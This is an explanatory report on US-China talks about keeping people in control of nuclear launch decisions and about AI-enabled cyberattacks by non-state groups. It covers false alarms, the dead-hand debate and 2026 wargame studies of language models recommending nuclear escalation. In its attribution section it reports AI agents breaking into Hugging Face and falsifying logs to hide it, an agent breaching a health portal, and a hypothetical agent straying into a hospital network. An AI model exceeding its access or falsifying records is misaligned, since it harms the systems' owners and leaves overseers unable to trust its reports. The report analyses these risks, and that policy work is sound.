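# US-China cooperation on human control of nuclear decisions and on AI-enabled cyberattacks by non-state groups

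## What are the two problems, and why are they discussed together?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and both have nuclear weapons. Their governments compete over AI but also discuss its dangers, two of which have drawn official attention in both capitals. The first is that AI could come to make or distort a decision to use nuclear weapons. Even a president who makes that decision alone could rely on a false picture assembled by software. The second is that AI could let a handful of criminals or terrorists carry out attacks on computer networks that once required a state's staff and money.

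Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the Trump administration and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general and does not imply a system more capable than people.) The two governments also agreed to open an incident channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Before the September summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed how to communicate about AI agents that get out of control and about cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (Arab48, 2026), an Arabic-language news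 report.

### From a warning to a launch

Where AI could do harm depends on how a government reaches a nuclear decision. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. The American NC3 consists of some 200 to 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which also serve conventional forces. Other nuclear states have different systems. China's is much simpler and has less Cold War hardware to refit, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) note in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. But American official documents describe the decision process in some detail, and it has six stages: detection, assessment, advice, decision, authentication of the order, and execution.

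Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars then track the missile. Much of this stage is already automated. Software compares the signals with preset thresholds and raises an alert when they exceed them. People at command centres watch the displays and confirm what they see by voice with the crews at the sensor sites. Newer AI could pick unusual patterns out of the data faster than today's programs do.

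Assessment determines whether what the sensors have detected is an attack. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, judges whether the sensor data are valid. Under a safeguard called dual phenomenology, two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared, should report the same event. Saltini and colleagues describe this as a condition for any alert. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* uses softer wording, saying that the two sources "help clarify the operational situation". Software merges the feeds and characterises the threat, and AI could in future help to tell warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. But if a single model read both feeds, one error in that model could corrupt the evidence from both sensors, and the safeguard would be weaker than it looked.

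On an emergency conference call, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders tell the president what seems to be coming and what the options are. Many of the options are prepared war plans, kept in a book that an aide carries near the president at all times. With enough time, Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, can draw up another. Software in the command centres already displays options and their likely consequences. An AI system could go much further, recommending a course of action within moments and re-ranking the possible strikes as new intelligence came in.

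This stage worries many specialists. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, gathered 30 people from nuclear and AI policy for a workshop. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the participants rated maintenance and logistics as low-risk uses of AI, and planning, targeting and decision support as higher-risk ones. They reasoned that AI helps most where real data exist and a person has time to check the output. Neither condition holds when AI is used to forecast how an adversary will behave in a nuclear crisis.

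The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no agreement from the military or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Because other stages take up some of that time, some analysts estimate that the president has less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. That estimate assumes launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack and before it lands. The president can also wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive. No American software makes this decision today, although it could in principle. A 2021 paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative listed automated retaliatory launch among the functions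 that AI might take on.

Authentication establishes that the order is genuine, not that it is wise. The president reads out codes from a card known as the "biscuit", and the secretary of defense or another official would then generally verify that the order came from the president, according to Brookings (2020). If officers doubt that an order is legal, the Congressional Research Service considers consultation, and perhaps a changed order, more likely than a refusal. AI could help verify identities and signals, but a system that can wrongly accept a message creates a new way for a false order to get through. Congress addressed this risk in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes the act's policy statement that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities".

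STRATCOM and the crews of the silos, submarines and bombers handle execution. Once a person has decided to launch, pre-programmed systems quickly compose the coded launch message. Air Force and Space Force officers want AI to help deliver it, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. If communication links are jammed or destroyed, software could find a working route faster than any operator. The same act of Congress also calls for "positive human actions" at this stage, so that even a valid order requires people to act before a weapon is launched.

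### Human control, stage by stage

Most of the AI in this sequence is decision-support software, used in detection, assessment and advice. It sorts data, assesses a situation or recommends actions to the person who decides. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that military AI in general also consists mainly of such tools, and much less of machines that choose for themselves.

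A human in the loop means that a system cannot take a given step until a person approves it. The message software is an example, because it produces a launch order only after the president has decided. A human on the loop means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The automatic alert at the detection stage comes close to this, because the software raises it unprompted and officers then review it and can dismiss it. On-the-loop control is fairly harmless at that stage, but at the execution stage it would mean that missiles are launched unless somebody intervenes in time. The officers quoted in The War Zone rule out a machine that decides alone on nuclear use, but they also insist that people will be "in or at least on the loop", and how safe that is depends heavily on which stage they mean.

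The stage matters just as much for official promises. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer. The word "informing" means the promise also covers detection, assessment and advice. The Biden-Xi wording covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so software could take over everything that leads up to the decision without breaking that promise.

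Meaningful human control is a stricter standard than either kind of loop because it requires a person with the information, time and authority to refuse, rather than formal approval alone. A president who has six minutes, a single recommendation on a screen and no way to see the raw data is in the loop and has full legal authority, but has little meaningful control. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, weakens that control further. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop heard that considerable research documents this bias. Governments have not agreed on what meaningful control requires in practice.

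Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that governments find it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches missiles on its own, though they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. AI that shapes what the president sees is harder to disavow because militaries want it. Russia Matters' *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* reports that all the nuclear-weapon states that one research project examined see value in AI for early detection, situational awareness and decision support.

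### Who is behind a cyberattack

The cyber problem concerns non-state groups, meaning criminals, terrorists or others who act without a government's direction. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, warned in the newspaper Mint that such groups could use AI for "cyberattacks that paralyze critical infrastructure" and that they threaten both the United States and China. This is a forecast, but one reason to take it seriously is the spread of open-weight models, AI models whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a criminal's account, but it cannot cut off a criminal who has downloaded a copy.

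A group is "non-state" if it isn't acting on a government's orders, but the target of an attack can't easily tell whether it is. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were in Chicago and investigators traced the intrusion to computers in China, there would be at least four possible explanations.

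- Officers of a Chinese military cyber unit broke in on orders. This is a state unit, and Beijing has attacked the United States.
- A private hacking firm broke in because a ministry paid it and named the target. This is a proxy, a group that a government directs. Beijing is still behind the attack but can more easily deny it.
- A gang broke in to extort a ransom and chose the hospital itself. This is a non-state group. Beijing may have known nothing about it and may be quite happy to see the gang in prison.
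- A software company gave an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, some unrelated job, and the agent went beyond its instructions and into the hospital's network. Nobody chose the hospital at all.

The same four cases apply if the hospital is in Shanghai instead of Chicago and the trail leads to California. The hospital is hypothetical, but real agents have gone astray. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

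Each case calls for a different response. The victim's government will want to deter or retaliate against a state unit or a proxy. It needs the other country's police to deal with a gang, and if the attacker is an errant agent, it needs to quickly call whoever can shut it down. Retaliation in either of the last two cases would punish a government that had not ordered the attack. AI may also make the cases harder to tell apart. A very sophisticated attack used to be a hint, though never proof, that a state was responsible, but that hint loses its value if a small group with a good model can do the same.

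The cyber and nuclear dangers overlap because an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network. Such interference could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked, according to the experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The worst outcome is called catalytic escalation, in which a third party's act sets off a conflict between two states because one blames the other for it.

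### Why one agenda holds both

The Super Intelligence Dialogue is a Track 1 dialogue, meaning one between governments. Track 2 talks are between unofficial experts. One example is the dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Two of its participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, made proposals on both nuclear systems and cyber operations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before the September 2026 summit. Sullivan values Track 2 talks but does not see them as a substitute for direct talks between governments.

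A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September agreement as one and distinguishes it from arms control. The agreement has no enforcement or verification. It also would not slow AI development in either country or shift the balance of AI power between them, which largely explains why two competitors could agree to it.

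The two dangers are alike in that neither government gains from an accidental nuclear war or from a gang or terrorist cell crippling a power grid. Nor does either have to give up a lead in AI to keep a person in charge of the launch decision, or to tell the other side that an attack came from criminals. In a speech on 10 November 2026, Bessent said that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences and would go on competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that their dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgment in command of the technology.

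There are also few alternatives. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome. Perry World House suspects that agreement may now be easier to reach where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on other AI or nuclear questions.

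The two countries' common interest is real but narrow. Sullivan recalls that the short statement of 2024 took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly anyone would argue for the opposite. Limits on decision support would be much harder to agree on, since both militaries expect decision support to give them an advantage. Even a warning about a criminal attack can be risky, because a government that explains how it was hit also tells its main rival where it is weak. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the incident channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

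## Why should a machine not decide to launch nuclear weapons?

In October 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack. Officers quickly recognised the mistake, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Much of the case against letting a machine decide on a launch rests on incidents like this, in which a warning system reported an attack and people worked out that there was none. Three later incidents are documented well enough to follow step by step.

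### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive. Missile crews under the Great Plains strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared to fire, as Forden, Podvig and Postol describe in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board.

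The attack looked real because it came from software that simulated one. NORAD had been testing the software on its warning computers, and the simulated attack crossed into the live display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. Press reports wrongly blamed a staff member for loading a training tape into the wrong computer.

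Officials recognised the error by checking the raw data. The early-warning satellites had detected no launches, and the radar sites weren't tracking any missiles. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so there was some scepticism from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. NORAD's briefers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. That is hard to reconcile with what NORAD concluded at eight minutes, and the briefers had an obvious interest in sounding calm.

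Seven months later, the fault was in the hardware. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command centres a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip worth 46 cents began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the false alarms of 3 June 1980 in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, but at 2:31 it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and a little later a display showed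 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit the United States. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a conference of senior commanders, which prompted an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. SAC ended its alert at 2:58.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, says the officers had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. Different command centres were seeing different numbers. NORAD's screen never showed the false missiles, because its data arrived by another route. This helped NORAD give the right answer, but it meant that NORAD couldn't see what it was sending to everyone else.

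NORAD then installed a program to catch the error and ran the same equipment again, hoping to reproduce it. The error came back on 6 June, but the program missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, but that the "human safeguards" had worked well. He also wanted to make sure repeated false alarms didn't lead people to ignore a real one.

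The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a much worse time. A few weeks earlier the Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very tense. That night a new satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. He reasoned mainly that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected nothing unusual. Russia Matters traces the alarm to a single satellite, Cosmos 1382.

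Western newspapers probably overstated Petrov's role when they called him the man who saved the world. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, points out that his story changed from interview to interview. The satellites were still being tested. Petrov had no power over a launch, and a higher command centre would have compared the satellite alarm with other sensors before anyone told the leadership.

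*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives a more basic reason against automatic launch. Soviet planners designed their launch procedure partly to avoid depending on uncertain warning data. They had considered launch on warning and rejected it as their main option. An alarm could at most lead the leadership to send a "preliminary command", which switched on the links that carry a launch order. The leaders would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. So Petrov was not the only safeguard against the false alarm starting a war.

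### How much an alarm proves

Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Over a million days, there would be about one real attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that an alarm signaled a real attack would therefore be only about 1%.

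In a severe crisis the chance beforehand might be one in a thousand. A million days like that would contain 1,000 attacks. The sensor would catch 990 of them and would still give about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would now mean about a 91% chance of attack. In general, if *p* is the chance of attack before the alarm, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of attack after an alarm = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*))

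The table adds a second sensor that is as good as the first and whose errors are independent of the first one's.

| Illustrative evidence | Prior chance one in a million | Prior chance one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor gives an alarm | about 1% | about 91% |
| Both sensors give an alarm | about 99% | over 99.9% |
| One gives an alarm, the other detects nothing | about 0.01% | about 9% |

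The jump from 1% to 91% comes entirely from the change in *p*, which no sensor measures. Estimating *p* requires judging whether there is a crisis, what the other government wants, and whether attacking now would make any sense for it. A computer can do the division more reliably than any officer, and an AI system could estimate *p* from the same diplomatic and intelligence reports that the president's advisers read. But nobody could check that estimate against a record of past nuclear attacks, and an error by a factor of a thousand would be enough to make a probable false alarm look like a probable attack.

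People can misjudge *p* too. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same American alarms could have had more dangerous results if tensions had been high or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time. Even a correct 91% isn't a good basis for a launch, since about one alarm in eleven would still be false.

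The real figures are messier but support the same conclusion. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences that officers called from January 1979 to June 1980 to evaluate a possible threat to North America. Four alarms went on to a conference of more senior people, and none of the four was an attack. One was caused by real missiles, which a Soviet submarine force had fired in a training exercise. The sensors had correctly detected the missiles, but it still took judgement to see that they were not a threat.

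A second sensor helps as much as the table suggests only if it fails independently. If it gives a false alarm every time the first one does, two alarms are no stronger evidence than one, and the figure stays at 1%. If it shares one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms, the figure for two alarms in calm times is about 9% instead of 99%. In June 1980, the same faulty equipment fed the displays at SAC and the Pentagon, which might have looked like two separate sources. Sunlight reflected off clouds can also cause false alarms, because it can look like a missile's exhaust to a satellite. Soviet designers put a second type of satellite in a different orbit, where the same reflection was much less likely to cause a false alarm at the same time. Forden and colleagues think this was at least part of the reason for the second fleet.

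### Data, deception, responsibility and time

Machine learning fits a model to many examples, and there are no examples of a nuclear exchange between two states. Developers would have to use exercises and simulations instead, which contain only what their designers thought of. A model trained this way could fail badly in a case like November 1979, when a simulated attack leaked into the live data, because that attack would look just like the ones it was trained on.

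An adversary can also try to fool the sensors with decoys, forged signals or a cyber intrusion. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater worried that a real attack might begin with a burst of planted false data, and they doubted that any checklist could cover every such case. An automatic rule makes the problem worse because anyone who learns it knows which signals would prevent a launch and which would cause one, and a third party might want to cause one.

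A signal can fit the rule even when nobody means to deceive. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket to study the Northern Lights. On Russian radar, its last stage climbed like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine, and it shed its nosecone at about the right height and speed. It was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the one that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A Trident there could have been meant to blind the radars before the main attack. Forden and colleagues are nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm at such a signal. They think President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders held back because Russian satellites watching the American missile fields had detected no launch. The Russians still tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

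A president who orders a nuclear launch is responsible for it and knows this beforehand. If software gives the order, responsibility is divided among the president who approved the rules, the officers who set the thresholds and the engineers who wrote the code, none of whom chose that particular strike. Rival governments also care about who is responsible. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly troubled by press reports that top American leaders had not known about the warning.

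The last difficulty is speed. In June 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and react to it, in a "chain reaction". An official could say only that he hoped the Soviet side had the same safeguards. SAC could reverse its decision to start the bombers' engines, and did so within minutes. If both sides' responses were automatic, each system could treat the other's precaution as further evidence of attack and respond in turn before either leader had made a call.

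### The case for automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union came closest to building an automatic system. Perimeter, which it developed in the 1980s, used command rockets that could transmit launch orders straight to the missile silos if an American strike had destroyed the normal chain of command. A reserve command post could give the order only if the leadership had already sent a preliminary command. The post also had to confirm that there had been nuclear explosions and that the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone.

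A serious argument for such a system is that leaders who know retaliation will follow even if they are dead have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, and an enemy has less to gain from killing them. Perimeter may well have made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait before launching.

Perimeter is a much weaker precedent for a machine that decides on its own. It needed explosions, not just an alarm, and probably people as well. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a "threatening period" after notifying the adversary. The idea did not get enough support, and the system never operated that way. It remains unknown how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had, and Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, was uneasy that a launch order depended on so few people and so much automation.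 The Soviet Union also didn't try to explain its command procedures to the United States, although a guarantee of retaliation can only deter an enemy who knows about it.

In the United States, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed going further. They argue that a president might have no chance to understand an attack, choose a response and send the order, and that deterrence would fail if an enemy came to believe this. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six minutes, much sooner than a ballistic missile, and stealthy cruise missiles may arrive with hardly any warning. Under their proposal, the president would approve responses in advance, and an AI system would detect the attack, pick the appropriate response and direct it. They stress that, unlike Perimeter, the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

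The time pressure they describe is real. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom told his superior it made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The false alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted 33 minutes from the first false reading to the end of Strategic Air Command's alert, longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia.

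The proposal met quick opposition. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described it as giving AI control over the launch button, and O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued against an American "dead hand". If new missiles are hard to detect, as the proposal assumes, an AI system could speed up the decision, but it would have to work from the same poor data as the president and be more willing to act on them.

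The larger problem with automatic retaliation is that speed matters much less if a country's forces can survive an attack and respond later. Lowther and McGiffin's first alternative is to build forces that can absorb a surprise attack, and then decide how to respond. They object that this would mean accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the leadership and a radical change to modernisation plans that already cost $494 billion over a decade. The last two objections have some weight. The first has less, because automatic retaliation wouldn't save the victims of the first strike either, except perhaps by destroying missiles that the enemy had not yet fired. As long as its submarines at sea can retaliate, a government can wait to find out whether an alarm is real before launching missiles it can't recall. The case for automation would be stronger for a state whose whole arsenal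 could be destroyed in one strike, although such a state would also run the greatest risk of launching on a false alarm.

Lowther and McGiffin themselves call automation one option among four, admit that AI's failures are "numerous", and concede that a system can't learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learned the board game Go. They suggest instead a narrower system that follows criteria set by its programmers. It wouldn't need to learn, but it would rely on the kind of checklist that Hart and Goldwater doubted.

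Defenders of automation can also point to how people behaved in these incidents. On 6 June 1980, SAC sent its crews running to their aircraft although everyone knew by then that the equipment was producing false missile warnings, and it kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. Three days earlier, the Pacific airborne command post took off after NORAD had judged the warning false, and it stayed up for hours. Machines can help with errors like these. After June, NORAD added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it.

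None of that requires letting a machine decide to launch. A program that stops a false alarm can only prevent a launch, whereas one with launch authority can cause it. But the human errors show that having a person at the console is not enough. People were useful in 1979, 1980 and 1983 because they had evidence that hadn't passed through the faulty part of the system: raw satellite data, radar, or the knowledge that a country starting a nuclear war would launch more than five missiles.

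Podvig draws a similar lesson from June 1980. The officers could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, but they still gave weight to a screen of random numbers. He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment of the situation instead. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the software had reached its assessment either.

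## What happens when AI advises people in a nuclear crisis?

The United States and China both say that a person must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But that person relies on information and recommendations from others, and decision-support software could supply a growing share of both. Its advice would be dangerous if it recommended escalation when restraint was wiser, people followed the recommendation, and nothing else in the command system stopped them. Researchers have run many tests of what AI models recommend and a few of whether people defer to AI, but there is almost no public evidence on how AI recommendations and human deference would combine in a command centre.

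### Twenty-one simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the experiment that attracted the most attention. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

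On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, and three games reached all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear threats and strikes.

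GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may be aggressive in another. He also concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario.

The 95% figure is easy to misread. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) makes it sound as if the models reached for nuclear weapons at nearly every opportunity. In fact it is a share of games, and a single tactical strike by either side was enough for a game to count. The two sides made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would have included at least one strike. To get to 95%, the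 chance per choice would have had to be about 9%. That is still alarmingly high, but it is a long way from 95%. (The same arithmetic is a reason to worry about a long crisis, in which an adviser that rarely recommends a strike gets many chances to do so.)

The game's accident rule also helped cause two of the three all-out wars. When a model made a nuclear move, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded but limited nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes this point. A simulation of a nuclear crisis should include accidents, but these could only escalate the conflict, and they are little evidence of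 what the models would have advised.

### Is it the model or the game?

The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that made the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so a model that was simply good at the game would have learned to escalate.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report a small test that points the same way in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players started using nuclear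 weapons.

This experiment was not a replication of Payne's, and it included only a few runs of each version. League and Dawson say they can't tell whether the missing goal or the free choice of moves made the difference. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying each factor separately. Those runs would be cheap and should be done before anyone draws firm conclusions about why models escalate.

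*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that AI models may favor escalation because of the text they are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer works discuss how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. The doubts officials express in private rarely reach a training set. This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it by changing the training text.

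Panda and Reddie also object that games between models can't predict how two human governments would behave, because they only produce data about models. This is a good reason not to treat Payne's results as a forecast of war, but it matters less for judging what sort of adviser a model would make.

A much larger experiment comes closer to that question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to advise real states in 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. In the half that concerned escalation in a crisis, the models chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

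Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Averaged across the models, 10% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the United States was asking, compared with 31% when North Korea was. The researchers don't call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

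Inconsistent answers are a bigger problem for an adviser. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who asked only once couldn't tell that the next run might recommend the opposite. But consistent answers aren't necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

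Small changes in the instructions can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in a fictional contest. Their side had nuclear weapons, the opponent had none, and a launch guaranteed victory. In the version where their side was already winning and did not need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to do all the reasoning in English raised the rate for the English prompt to 93%. When the English prompt instead told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

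GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 experiments, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Experiment | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis with another nuclear power, no deadline | Tactical use in 17% of games |
| Payne | The same two powers, with a deadline | Tactical use in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options | Under 2% of answers |
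| Touchent | One move against an opponent that can't retaliate | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

The rows measure different things, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, nobody could have predicted the other results from one test alone, so calling GPT-5.2 "escalatory" means little without specifying the task. None of the three experiments used Chinese prompts, so they provide little evidence about what a model would tell a Chinese commander.

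### The experiments of 2024

Two earlier studies started this line of research. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

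Some of this has changed with later models. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back so consistently that its opponents learned to exploit its restraint, and it lost every such game against another model. The unpredictability remains, as the 43% agreement rate shows.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Their aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had a model simulate a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models failed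 to reflect the players' backgrounds.

Newer models do better at the related task of describing their opponents' different habits, which they mostly got right in Payne's games. But Payne didn't ask them to imitate particular people, and none of the 2026 experiments described here included human players. So the 2024 comparison with experts is still valuable, even though its models are long out of date.

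### Do people follow the advice?

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI system or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

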